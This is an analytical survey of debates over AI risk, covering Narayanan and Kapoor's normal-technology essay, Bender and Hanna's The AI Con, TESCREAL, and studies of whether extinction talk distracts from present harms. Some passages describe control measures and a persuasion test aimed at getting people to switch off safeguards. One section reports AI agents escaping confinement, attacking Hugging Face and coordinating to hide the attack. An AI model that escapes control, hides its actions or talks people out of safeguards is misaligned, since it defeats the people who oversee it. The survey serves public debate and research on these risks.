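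They base the forecast on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they rearranged whole factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Most of the about 50 uses of predictive AI that the authors examined still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

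The essay also replaces "intelligence" with "capability", which is what a system can do, and "power", which is its ability to change the world around it. In its account, a catastrophe has two stages, in which growing capability gives a system power and people then lose control of it. A paper co-written by the philosopher John Hawthorne divides the extinction argument similarly, into the premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop it from turning into power. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong, and audit it regularly. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them.

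They expect the market to encourage such controls. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while Cruise lost its license after deploying its cars more aggressively and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where the harm is hard to trace to a product, competition made matters worse and regulators were slow.

The largest omission is military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. An army is the institution most likely to give a machine power deliberately. A sympathetic writer in Understanding AI considers automated weapons going rogue or being hacked one of the most plausible existential risks.

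Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Further measurements could settle whether it would hit, but the astronomers did not ignore the asteroid while they were unsure. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on misalignment for the same reason, so by "speculative" they do not mean that the risk is negligible.

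Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They trace these harms to people and organizations that use AI for their own ends. This is close to Crawford's view, but it depends on AI being a normal technology.

### The reply from AI 2027, and the view in 2026

Also in April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have since debated Narayanan or Kapoor three times. The project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the normal-technology essay, including that adoption is slow, that progress has speed limits, that control is sufficient without alignment, and that governments can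 put speculative risks aside.

Slow adoption in hospitals and courts is good evidence that AI won't transform the whole economy overnight. It is weaker evidence against the fast scenario, which can begin inside one company that uses AI to improve AI and has strong reasons to adopt its own tools quickly. In that scenario, the disagreement over control matters more, because the safeguards would have to work on systems that outsiders had not yet seen.

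People who disagree about the nature of AI can still agree about policy. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* calls the view of AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". But its author thinks the policy conclusions of the essay it criticizes may be right, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous when the technology is abnormal.

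It is less clear how well the defense is going. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* defends resilience against a writer who thought AI's economic effects looked normal but its dangers in hacking and biology did not, and who wanted to restrict what companies could release. The essay rejects those restrictions, but it also has to explain why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, which casts some doubt on Narayanan's claim that we're on track.

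Kapoor and Narayanan kept to their view in 2026. In June their newsletter still described its subject as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". In August *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented Narayanan's main worry as AI exposing who already knows how to think.

Narayanan and Kapoor have at least said what could prove them wrong. They told governments to watch how fast people adopt AI for important tasks, and to be ready to change course. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion needs a strict test. In their view, an experiment in which a chatbot talks people into giving a £20 bonus to charity is weak evidence, because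 people often give to charity anyway. A better test would be whether a system could persuade the people in charge of its safeguards to turn them off.

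## The AI Con: doomers and boosters as one camp

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a machine will escape human control, but they want researchers to study the possibility. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the DAIR Institute, think people should stop discussing AI in those terms. In *The AI Con* (2025), they describe talk of doom as part of the sales pitch for AI, a stronger claim about motive than any of the other four books makes.

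### "Stochastic Parrots" and the dispute at Google

Bender was already known for "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that the pause letter cited against its authors' wishes. Two of her co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Bender and her co-authors asked whether language models were getting too big. Training the models took a great deal of energy, and the text used to train them contained prejudices and was too vast for anyone to check. They also worried that readers would mistake fluent output for the words of somebody who meant something.

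The title comes from Bender's account of how the models work. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Every word has a form (its spelling or sound) and a meaning, and fluent speakers nearly always encounter the two together. In KQED's podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender explains that a language model captures only which bits of words go together. It can string likely pieces together, much as a parrot repeats sounds, but it has nothing to communicate.

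In late 2020, before the paper came out, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the company's employees. They said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google said it had accepted her resignation, though she maintained it had fired her. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents. The published paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", the name that also appears in the show notes to Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025). Hanna had worked on the same team as Gebru and later joined her at DAIR.

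The episode helps explain why these critics distrust what AI companies say about danger. It is also some evidence that a company will discourage research on the present harms of its own products. But the quarrel was about energy, prejudice and the quality of a paper, so it doesn't show that talk of extinction drew attention away from those harms.

### "AI" as a marketing term

Bender and Hanna call AI "a marketing term" that people use when they can profit from making a technology seem human. They point out that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI. They prefer to speak of automation and sort the products into five kinds: software that makes decisions, classifies things, recommends things, transcribes or translates, and generates text or images. They accept that some of these products work well, such as spell-checkers and programs that help radiologists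 decide which part of a scan to examine. But they object that a single name makes every product look cleverer. Someone impressed by a chatbot may then trust software that decides who gets welfare benefits, as though the same intelligence ran both.

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name was a sales device from the start. John McCarthy, who coined it, needed a label that would unite a mixed set of research problems and appeal to a funder. He also wanted to distance himself from Norbert Wiener, whose neighboring field was called cybernetics.

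The 2023 Writers Guild of America strike shows how the label can affect wages. It lasted 148 days, as Hanna recalls in Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*. The Hollywood writers wanted more money from streaming services, but they also feared that producers would have chatbots turn half-formed ideas into scripts and then hire writers to fix them. The writers would be paid for a rewrite, which pays much less than an original script. According to the Publishers Weekly review *The AI Con*, studios planned to pay the lower rate even when the changes were so extensive that the script was effectively new.

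In this example, the studio only has to be able to say that a script already exists, even if the chatbot wrote it badly. This answers an objection in *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review on Substack, which argues that AI cannot both produce useless text and replace writers. *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna's own summary of the book, says that the tools perform just well enough for employers to cut careers short and rehire people cheaply to fix the output. The contract that ended the strike barred studios from using AI text to undermine a writer's credit.

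The argument about the name does less damage to the extinction argument. Bender and Hanna object that AI and general intelligence have no accepted definition. The Substack reviewer replies that explosions are also hard to define precisely but still happen. Someone who fears extinction could also adopt Bender and Hanna's vocabulary and say that people might automate planning, hacking and software design until they can no longer stop the result, and this claim would be just as likely to be true as the original.

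### Five steps against doomers and boosters

The sixth chapter takes its title from HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and according to its subtitle, it explains why neither doomers nor boosters make sense. Its five-step argument combines all three claims in this dispute.

1. Doomers and boosters share a belief. Bender and Hanna call them "two sides of the same coin" because both regard autonomous, powerful machines as inevitable, and as beneficial in the end "if we play our cards right". Bender and Hanna think the belief is false, so this is an improbability claim.

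2. The belief advertises the product. Bender told KQED that anyone who says a system is powerful enough to kill us all is also saying that it is very powerful. This is the weaker motive claim.

3. "AI safety" works on invented scenarios. netwars' *The AI Con*, a favorable review by Wendy Grossman, quotes the phrase "fake scenarios" and mentions HAL and Bostrom's paper-clip machine. Bender and Hanna want the effort to go to real problems instead, so they are making an improbability claim and an attention claim together.

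4. People who sincerely worried about humanity would put the climate first. This is a motive claim, because it casts doubt on the reasons people give for their work.

5. The fear and the hope both descend from transhumanism, the wish to transcend human limits through technology, and from eugenics, the movement to "improve" the population by controlling who has children. This is mainly a claim about values, and comes closest to the motive claim. Bender and Hanna attach an attention claim to it when they write that suffering in poorer countries "is ignored for hypothetical threats of rogue algorithms".

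The first step needs an argument that such machines will not be built, and the hostile review quotes four reasons from the chapter: what companies now sell as AI doesn't work for most people on earth or help them, AI has no clear definition, there is no solid evidence that current research leads towards it, and mass automation is not socially desirable. Only the third is about how likely the machines are. The fourth is a reason to refuse the technology, and a person who fears extinction would gladly agree with that reason.

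Bender and Hanna make their boldest claim about attention and motive earlier, in the book's opening pages. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, began a forum on AI by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI killing everybody. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" and say it leaves people too distracted to see daily harms. They contrast it with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters after software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a frame from a surveillance video. Detroit police also held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error.

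Both arrests were outrages, but they are poor evidence of distraction because police arrested Williams in January 2020 and Woodruff in February 2023, before the pause letter, the extinction statement and Schumer's forum. The word "ruse" is also a problem. A ruse, like a con, requires somebody who knows it is false, yet a page later Bender and Hanna write that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing and that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". That concession supports only the weaker claim about motive. Scroll.in's favorable review adopts the stronger one, saying that the hype "is meant to distract us" from concrete harms.

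### Whether sincere people would put the climate first

Bender and Hanna write that people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" should do all they can to win political support for cutting carbon emissions. Instead, they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy. Walters (2025) quotes the passage in *The ouroboros of hype*, a favorable review for the design magazine Eye, as an example of how directly Bender and Hanna address environmental harm. In their own summary, they add that backup generators for data centers are likely to cause more respiratory illness in some of the poorest places in the United States.

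The accusation is fair against some people. A company head who says that AI might end humanity, but builds larger models anyway, has a lot to justify. He would have just as much to justify if his data centers ran entirely on solar power, so climate concerns add little to the case against him. The accusation is unfair to people who warn of extinction and don't build AI. Many of them want companies to stop training larger models, which would also reduce emissions.

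The charge of insincerity also depends on the claim that extinction is improbable. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. If he believes that, and knows how many people already work on the climate, he can choose to work on AI without hypocrisy. His estimate may be badly wrong, but he could still hold it sincerely. Bender and Hanna would have to refute it before they could infer anything about his sincerity.

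Bender and Hanna's summary has a section headed "AI is not going to kill us all, but climate change might." Few climate scientists expect warming to cause human extinction, though it could kill a great many people. If a danger that only might kill everyone deserves urgent work, the disagreement is about whether AI might kill everyone too.

Bender has a better case against people who say AI will rescue the climate. She told Hendrix that this was "magical thinking", because people already know what to do about emissions and the obstacles are political and social. More calculation won't remove them. Her argument counts against boosters who want to burn more gas now in the hope that future AI will solve the problem, but doomers need not share that hope.

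People disagree about how much AI adds to the problem. The Substack reviewer estimates that 100 chatbot requests use about a tenth of one percent of a person's daily power, and complains that Bender and Hanna mostly cite totals. But small amounts per person can still add up to a large total, and the total determines how many power plants a region needs. Neither figure is evidence of whether people who say they fear extinction are sincere.

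### The TESCREAL thesis

For the last step, Bender and Hanna draw on "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism, as above.
- Extropianism, an optimistic version of transhumanism from the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that a technological singularity is coming and that people should help bring it about safely.
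- Cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through space and merging with machines.
- Rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning, which grew up largely around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- Effective altruism, the attempt to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good.
- Longtermism, the concern for the far future that Gebru and Bender had already blamed for the pause letter.

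Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and funders, and that they descend from the Anglo-American eugenics of the early 20th century. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Eugenicists wanted to breed better people, while transhumanists want to make them by genetic or digital means, but Gebru and Torres think both rank human beings by ability, above all by intelligence. They also argue that this outlook drives the race to build AGI. In this outlook, AGI would bring paradise to trillions of future minds if made well, and would destroy that future along with us if made badly, so Gebru and Torres put the hope and the fear in one bundle.

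Bjarnason's *AI and Esoteric Fascism* reproduces some of their evidence. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if intellectual achievement continued to be associated with having fewer children, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He added that IQ scores had in fact been rising, and that evolution is too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtake it. Yudkowsky tweeted about a fall in IQ scores in Norway, but said it was not due to "immigration or dysgenic reproduction". Both men were comfortable discussing an idea from eugenics, which supports the claim of descent, but in these passages they raised it and then set it aside. Bostrom's 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list is worse, because he wrote in it that black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologized for the email in 2023.

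Even a full account of the extinction argument's intellectual origins would not show that it is wrong, just as O'Neil's sorting of futurists by sex and wealth did not. The Substack reviewer notes that a eugenicist founded Planned Parenthood, and that this tells us little about whether it is a good institution.

Bender and Hanna have an answer, because they call these ideologies eugenicist in their "origins and implications", and their point about implications doesn't depend on history. Suppose a trillion people may live in the future, and that some project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project would then be worth a million lives on average:

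1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000,000

A charity certain to save 100,000 people this year would rank lower in this comparison, and most of the people left to die without it would be poor. This is a serious objection to longtermism, regardless of who invented longtermism.

The reviewer replies that longtermists don't have to neglect the present, and credits effective altruists with funding charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. More importantly, people don't have to be longtermists to oppose extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive, including the people Bender and Hanna speak for. The objection therefore counts against spending heavily on tiny reductions in risk for the sake of trillions of people not yet born, but has little force against someone who thinks the danger is large and near.

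Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* applies the thesis to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill us all. The article's title is about the ancestry of their ideas, but it also mentions Yudkowsky's failed predictions, which are more relevant. In 1996 he predicted that the singularity would come in 2021, and he also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. Those mistakes are a reason to trust his later forecasts less, whatever his views on human enhancement.

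### One camp or several

Crawford called utopians and dystopians twins because they share a mistake. Bender and Hanna treat them as one camp, which implies that they want similar things, and some of them do. Hanna told KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people or move in the same circles, and that many people focused on "AI alignment" work in the industry and don't oppose building AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic fit her description well, since they signed the extinction statement and kept competing to build more powerful systems.

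Other people who share the premise reject the program. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and impose criminal penalties on companies whose systems break the law. Neither can regard the technology as inevitable, since banning it would then be pointless.

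| | Thinks companies may soon build superhuman AI | Wants companies to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of the leading AI companies | Yes | Yes, though some want a slower pace |
| Campaigners for a ban | Yes | No |
| Bender and Hanna | No | No |

The campaigners agree with the companies about what is possible, but with Bender and Hanna about what to do. *The AI Con* groups people by their view of what is possible because Bender and Hanna think that belief does the damage, by making the product look irresistible. That may be true of an investor who hears a company head describe the danger, but it is hard to see how it applies to a legislator who hears the same description and decides to make the product illegal.

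Bender and Hanna also reject alignment research because, they argue, it presupposes that AI is inevitable. The reviewer replies that people can prepare for biological weapons without thinking that someone is bound to develop them. The same holds for AI, although a company can still use alignment research as an excuse to keep developing it.

### A book from late 2024

Bender and Hanna say in their preface that they are writing in late 2024, from what feels like the height of the bubble. Walters noticed that the book had missed the events of 2025, including the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He liked it anyway, comparing it to a pail of ice-cold water and recommending it to readers outside universities. He mostly praises its case studies of policing, housing and social care, and its account of the badly paid workers behind supposedly automatic systems.

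The Substack reviewer thought the book would have described the AI of 2020 fairly well. Bender and Hanna call ChatGPT souped-up autocomplete, and the reviewer objects that this covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and gives it further abilities. The reviewer also notes that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology. But the reviewer overstates the case too, summarizing Bender and Hanna's thesis as the claim that AI is mostly useless, without mentioning the uses they accept. The reviewer also finds something wrong on nearly every page, but never disputes the book's stories of wrongful arrests.

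Brad DeLong, an economist who went to the book's launch in Berkeley, took a position between the two. In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, DeLong (2025) agreed that a language model isn't an embryonic "DIGITAL GOD" or anything with humanlike thought. "But it is definitely a something!" he added, and he wanted to know what it was before trying to explain the hype.

Bender says people who point to rapid progress are offering "citations to the future". No one buys a car that does 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will do 50, she told KQED, and only AI companies expect customers to reason that way. This is sound advice for customers, but legislators also have to think about later models, because a law passed this year will apply to those models too.

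One of the book's own stories suggests how hype and substance can go together. In December 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students held a secret auction for a company that had no product and a website that showed only a name. All they had was a paper on their success with deep learning. Google won with a bid of $44 million. Bender and Hanna rightly describe the auction as the start of an era of money and hype, but the method in that paper also became the basis of nearly every system they discuss.

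### Their response to the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confinement and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Gebru and Bender responded in MIT Technology Review with "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype".

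They cite security experts who blame the attack on OpenAI's neglect of basic, well-established precautions and see no need to talk of models being out of control. OpenAI may well have been negligent, but that explains only how the agents got out. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes some 1,200 agents that then coordinated the attack, and attempts to hide it, on message boards they had built for themselves. Even if OpenAI is to blame, people would still want to know what kind of agents these were.

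Gebru and Bender also discuss OpenAI's announcements in mathematics. They report that mathematicians who were amazed at first later found the results less new than they had seemed, and that some accused the company of plagiarism. They think companies concentrate on mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to tune a system on such problems. This explanation is helpful, and it gives a reason not to assume equal progress in medicine or teaching. The argument has also changed considerably since *The AI Con*, where the example of a scientific language model is Galactica, which Meta withdrew in 2022 after three days because it made up facts and citations. By 2026 the complaint was that the proofs borrowed too much from other people.

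Bender and Hanna have dismissed calls to slow down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Five days later, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) offered a reading list to people frightened by the news. It put the word "whistleblower" in quotation marks and mocked "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions", a reference to Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both talking about an AI apocalypse. It said that policymakers who believed in this apocalypse were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech".

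Bender made the motive claim in its stronger form that November. Asked in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes, and described them as a fantasy that leaves people thinking they had better buy the technology as soon as possible. She offered no evidence about anyone's intentions in that answer, which leaves open whether company conduct supplies any. Her complaint about the press is better supported. Prospect quotes her on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which reporters treat people from the industry as the experts and everyone else as a skeptic. Engineers at Anthropic know things about its models that outsiders don't, but that gives them no special knowledge of how laws, armies or labor markets will respond.

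In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender asked regulators to pay attention to harms to the environment, labor, education and healthcare. She had been more specific about a remedy in April, after a talk at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. When Horgan asked her what hope there was of stopping or slowing AI, she pointed to the many communities and politicians who oppose new data centers (*An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, 2026). They object mostly because of electricity prices, home values and pollution. But companies need data centers to train larger models, so a town that refuses one also gives some help to people who want a pause because they fear extinction.

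## Whether extinction talk reduces attention to present harms

The five books offer little evidence on whether extinction talk reduces attention to present harms. Crawford and Broussard mostly discuss where attention should go, and the wrongful arrests that Bender and Hanna cite happened before the publicity they blame. The claim that extinction talk reduces attention is still causal, so evidence can count for or against it. Researchers have looked for such evidence in surveys, news archives, search data and grants, and legislators have since passed or rejected laws on both kinds of harm.

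### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the claim from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rebuilt them as a single argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies frame the discussion around future risks.
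4. It leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.

The second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. It follows from the two premises that extinction talk does distract from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues criticize both premises and call the claims "largely unsupported".

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues find limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. They point out that Google's chief executive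 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Politicians have also addressed present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to spend money removing prejudice from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider that useless.

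One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the paper's examples are worth checking. Some of them are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it is evidence only of what one administration cared about in 2023. Newsom's veto shows that a bill about catastrophe failed, but not that the bill took up no attention, since legislators, their staff and lobbyists had spent much of the year on it. Swoboda and colleagues do show that the critics have not proved their case, though someone might still prove it with better evidence.

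### Share, number and cause

People who argue about attention often measure different things. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 stories about AI one year and 5,000 in a later year, and stories about present harms rise from 200 to 800. The number of those stories has quadrupled, but their share has fallen from 20 percent to 16 percent. A critic who says present harms now get a smaller share of the coverage and an opponent who says they get more coverage than before would both be right.

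Which figure matters depends on what someone needs the attention for. A man who lost his benefits because of a software error needs one reporter to take up his case, and his chances are better when newspapers run 800 such stories. A campaigner who wants an hour with a minister is competing with everyone else who wants that hour, so the share matters more to her.

Neither figure shows whether extinction talk changed the coverage of present harms. Suppose that without extinction talk there would have been 4,000 stories in the later year, 900 of them about present harms. Extinction talk would then have reduced the number of stories about present harms by 100, even though that number quadrupled. If there would instead have been 3,500 stories, 600 of them about present harms, extinction talk would have added 200. Nobody can observe the same year without extinction talk, but an experiment can make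 a similar comparison on a small scale by showing warnings of extinction to some people and not to others.

### The survey experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this three times for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part more than once. They ran the first study on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans.

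Each study divided its participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with their opening text, on a different subject: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

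Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The three main questions were whether AI could cause the outcome ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant at the 5 percent level after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so chance alone would produce three or four "significant" results even if none of the hypotheses were true (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

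| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

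The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen, but six of the seven results are increases. Most of the increases are too small to distinguish from chance. Whatever they had read, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

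The one decrease, in the second study, deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. People who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance. The third study repeated the question with a larger sample and found a slight increase. Its reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the second study's is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

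The experiments are also better evidence about people's opinions than about how they divide scarce attention. A participant who gave extinction a ten could give wrongful arrests a ten as well. A closer test of the attention claim would give participants $100 to divide between a charity for people wronged by software and one that works on extinction. The participants also saw only a few headlines, once, and answered soon afterwards, whereas critics complain about years of coverage. By 2024 even the group that read nothing had lived through the previous year's publicity. If that publicity had already made everyone less concerned about present harms, comparing the groups would not show it.

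The experiments are least informative about editors, legislators and funders, who have to choose between issues because front pages, sessions and budgets are limited. A legislator could be as worried about biased hiring software as before and still give the afternoon to a hearing on superintelligence. In a University of Zurich notice, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize chatbots, also treats the finding as evidence only against distraction in individuals. It discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms, and it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'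 attention.

Some campaigners doubt that extinction warnings hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centered on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. They want campaigns for AI regulation to talk about more concrete harms. If they are right, extinction warnings have had little power to draw public attention away from present harms, and any distraction is more likely to have happened among lawmakers and grantmakers.

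### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort 42,853 articles and summarize every negative effect of AI that the articles reported, which produced 47,731 summaries. About half of the summaries concerned societal risks, and about 7 percent concerned existential risks.

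These figures make it hard to maintain that extinction dominated the news. They are less useful for judging whether it displaced other topics, because a single figure for nearly three years can hide a few weeks of heavy extinction coverage in mid-2023. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers from about three quarters of the articles they tried to collect, and newspapers that charge may differ from those that don't. One result favors the critics, since environmental risks came last of the six categories, below existential ones.

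*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared six countries and found most coverage in a category that combines socioeconomic and environmental harms. The environment seems to get more attention in this study probably because the category includes lost jobs and inequality, which are popular subjects. Coverage of every category except privacy and security differed between countries by more than chance would explain, so a finding about American newspapers may not hold elsewhere. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading American dailies and found that they emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

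Changes over time are harder to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' shares have risen while others' have fallen. But the total has been growing, so a theme's share can fall even as its number of reports rises. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. If the OECD's reports grew as fast, every 100 reports in 2022 would have become 225 by 2024, and a theme whose share fell from 10 percent to 6 percent would have gone from 10 reports to 13.5.

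Industry news may also have taken space from present harms. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2018 study of British media found that nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. That was five years before the extinction statement. If a newspaper's only technology reporter spends most of the week on product launches, the paper will neglect the teachers in O'Neil's book whether or not anyone discusses extinction.

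### Searches and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a late 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who asked whether concern about extinction had drawn interest or money away from people working on present harms. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to those worried about extinction.

He first compared Google searches in the months after ChatGPT's release with those in the months after the spring of 2023, when extinction was most in the news. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" all increased. ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI generally, so he also tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that wider interest. For ten of 14 topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they typically vary), searches for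 copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3.

The method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search. That is unlikely, and Grunewald called this evidence weak. The fall in copyright searches is still interesting, because the pause letter had left out the artists whose work went into the training data. Grunewald also found that Bender and Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster in those months. Reporters covering a dispute need someone to speak for each side, so a critic can win a larger audience by calling the subject a distraction.

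Grunewald's evidence on funding comes from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's DAIR Institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald acknowledged that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been made too early for the publicity to affect them.

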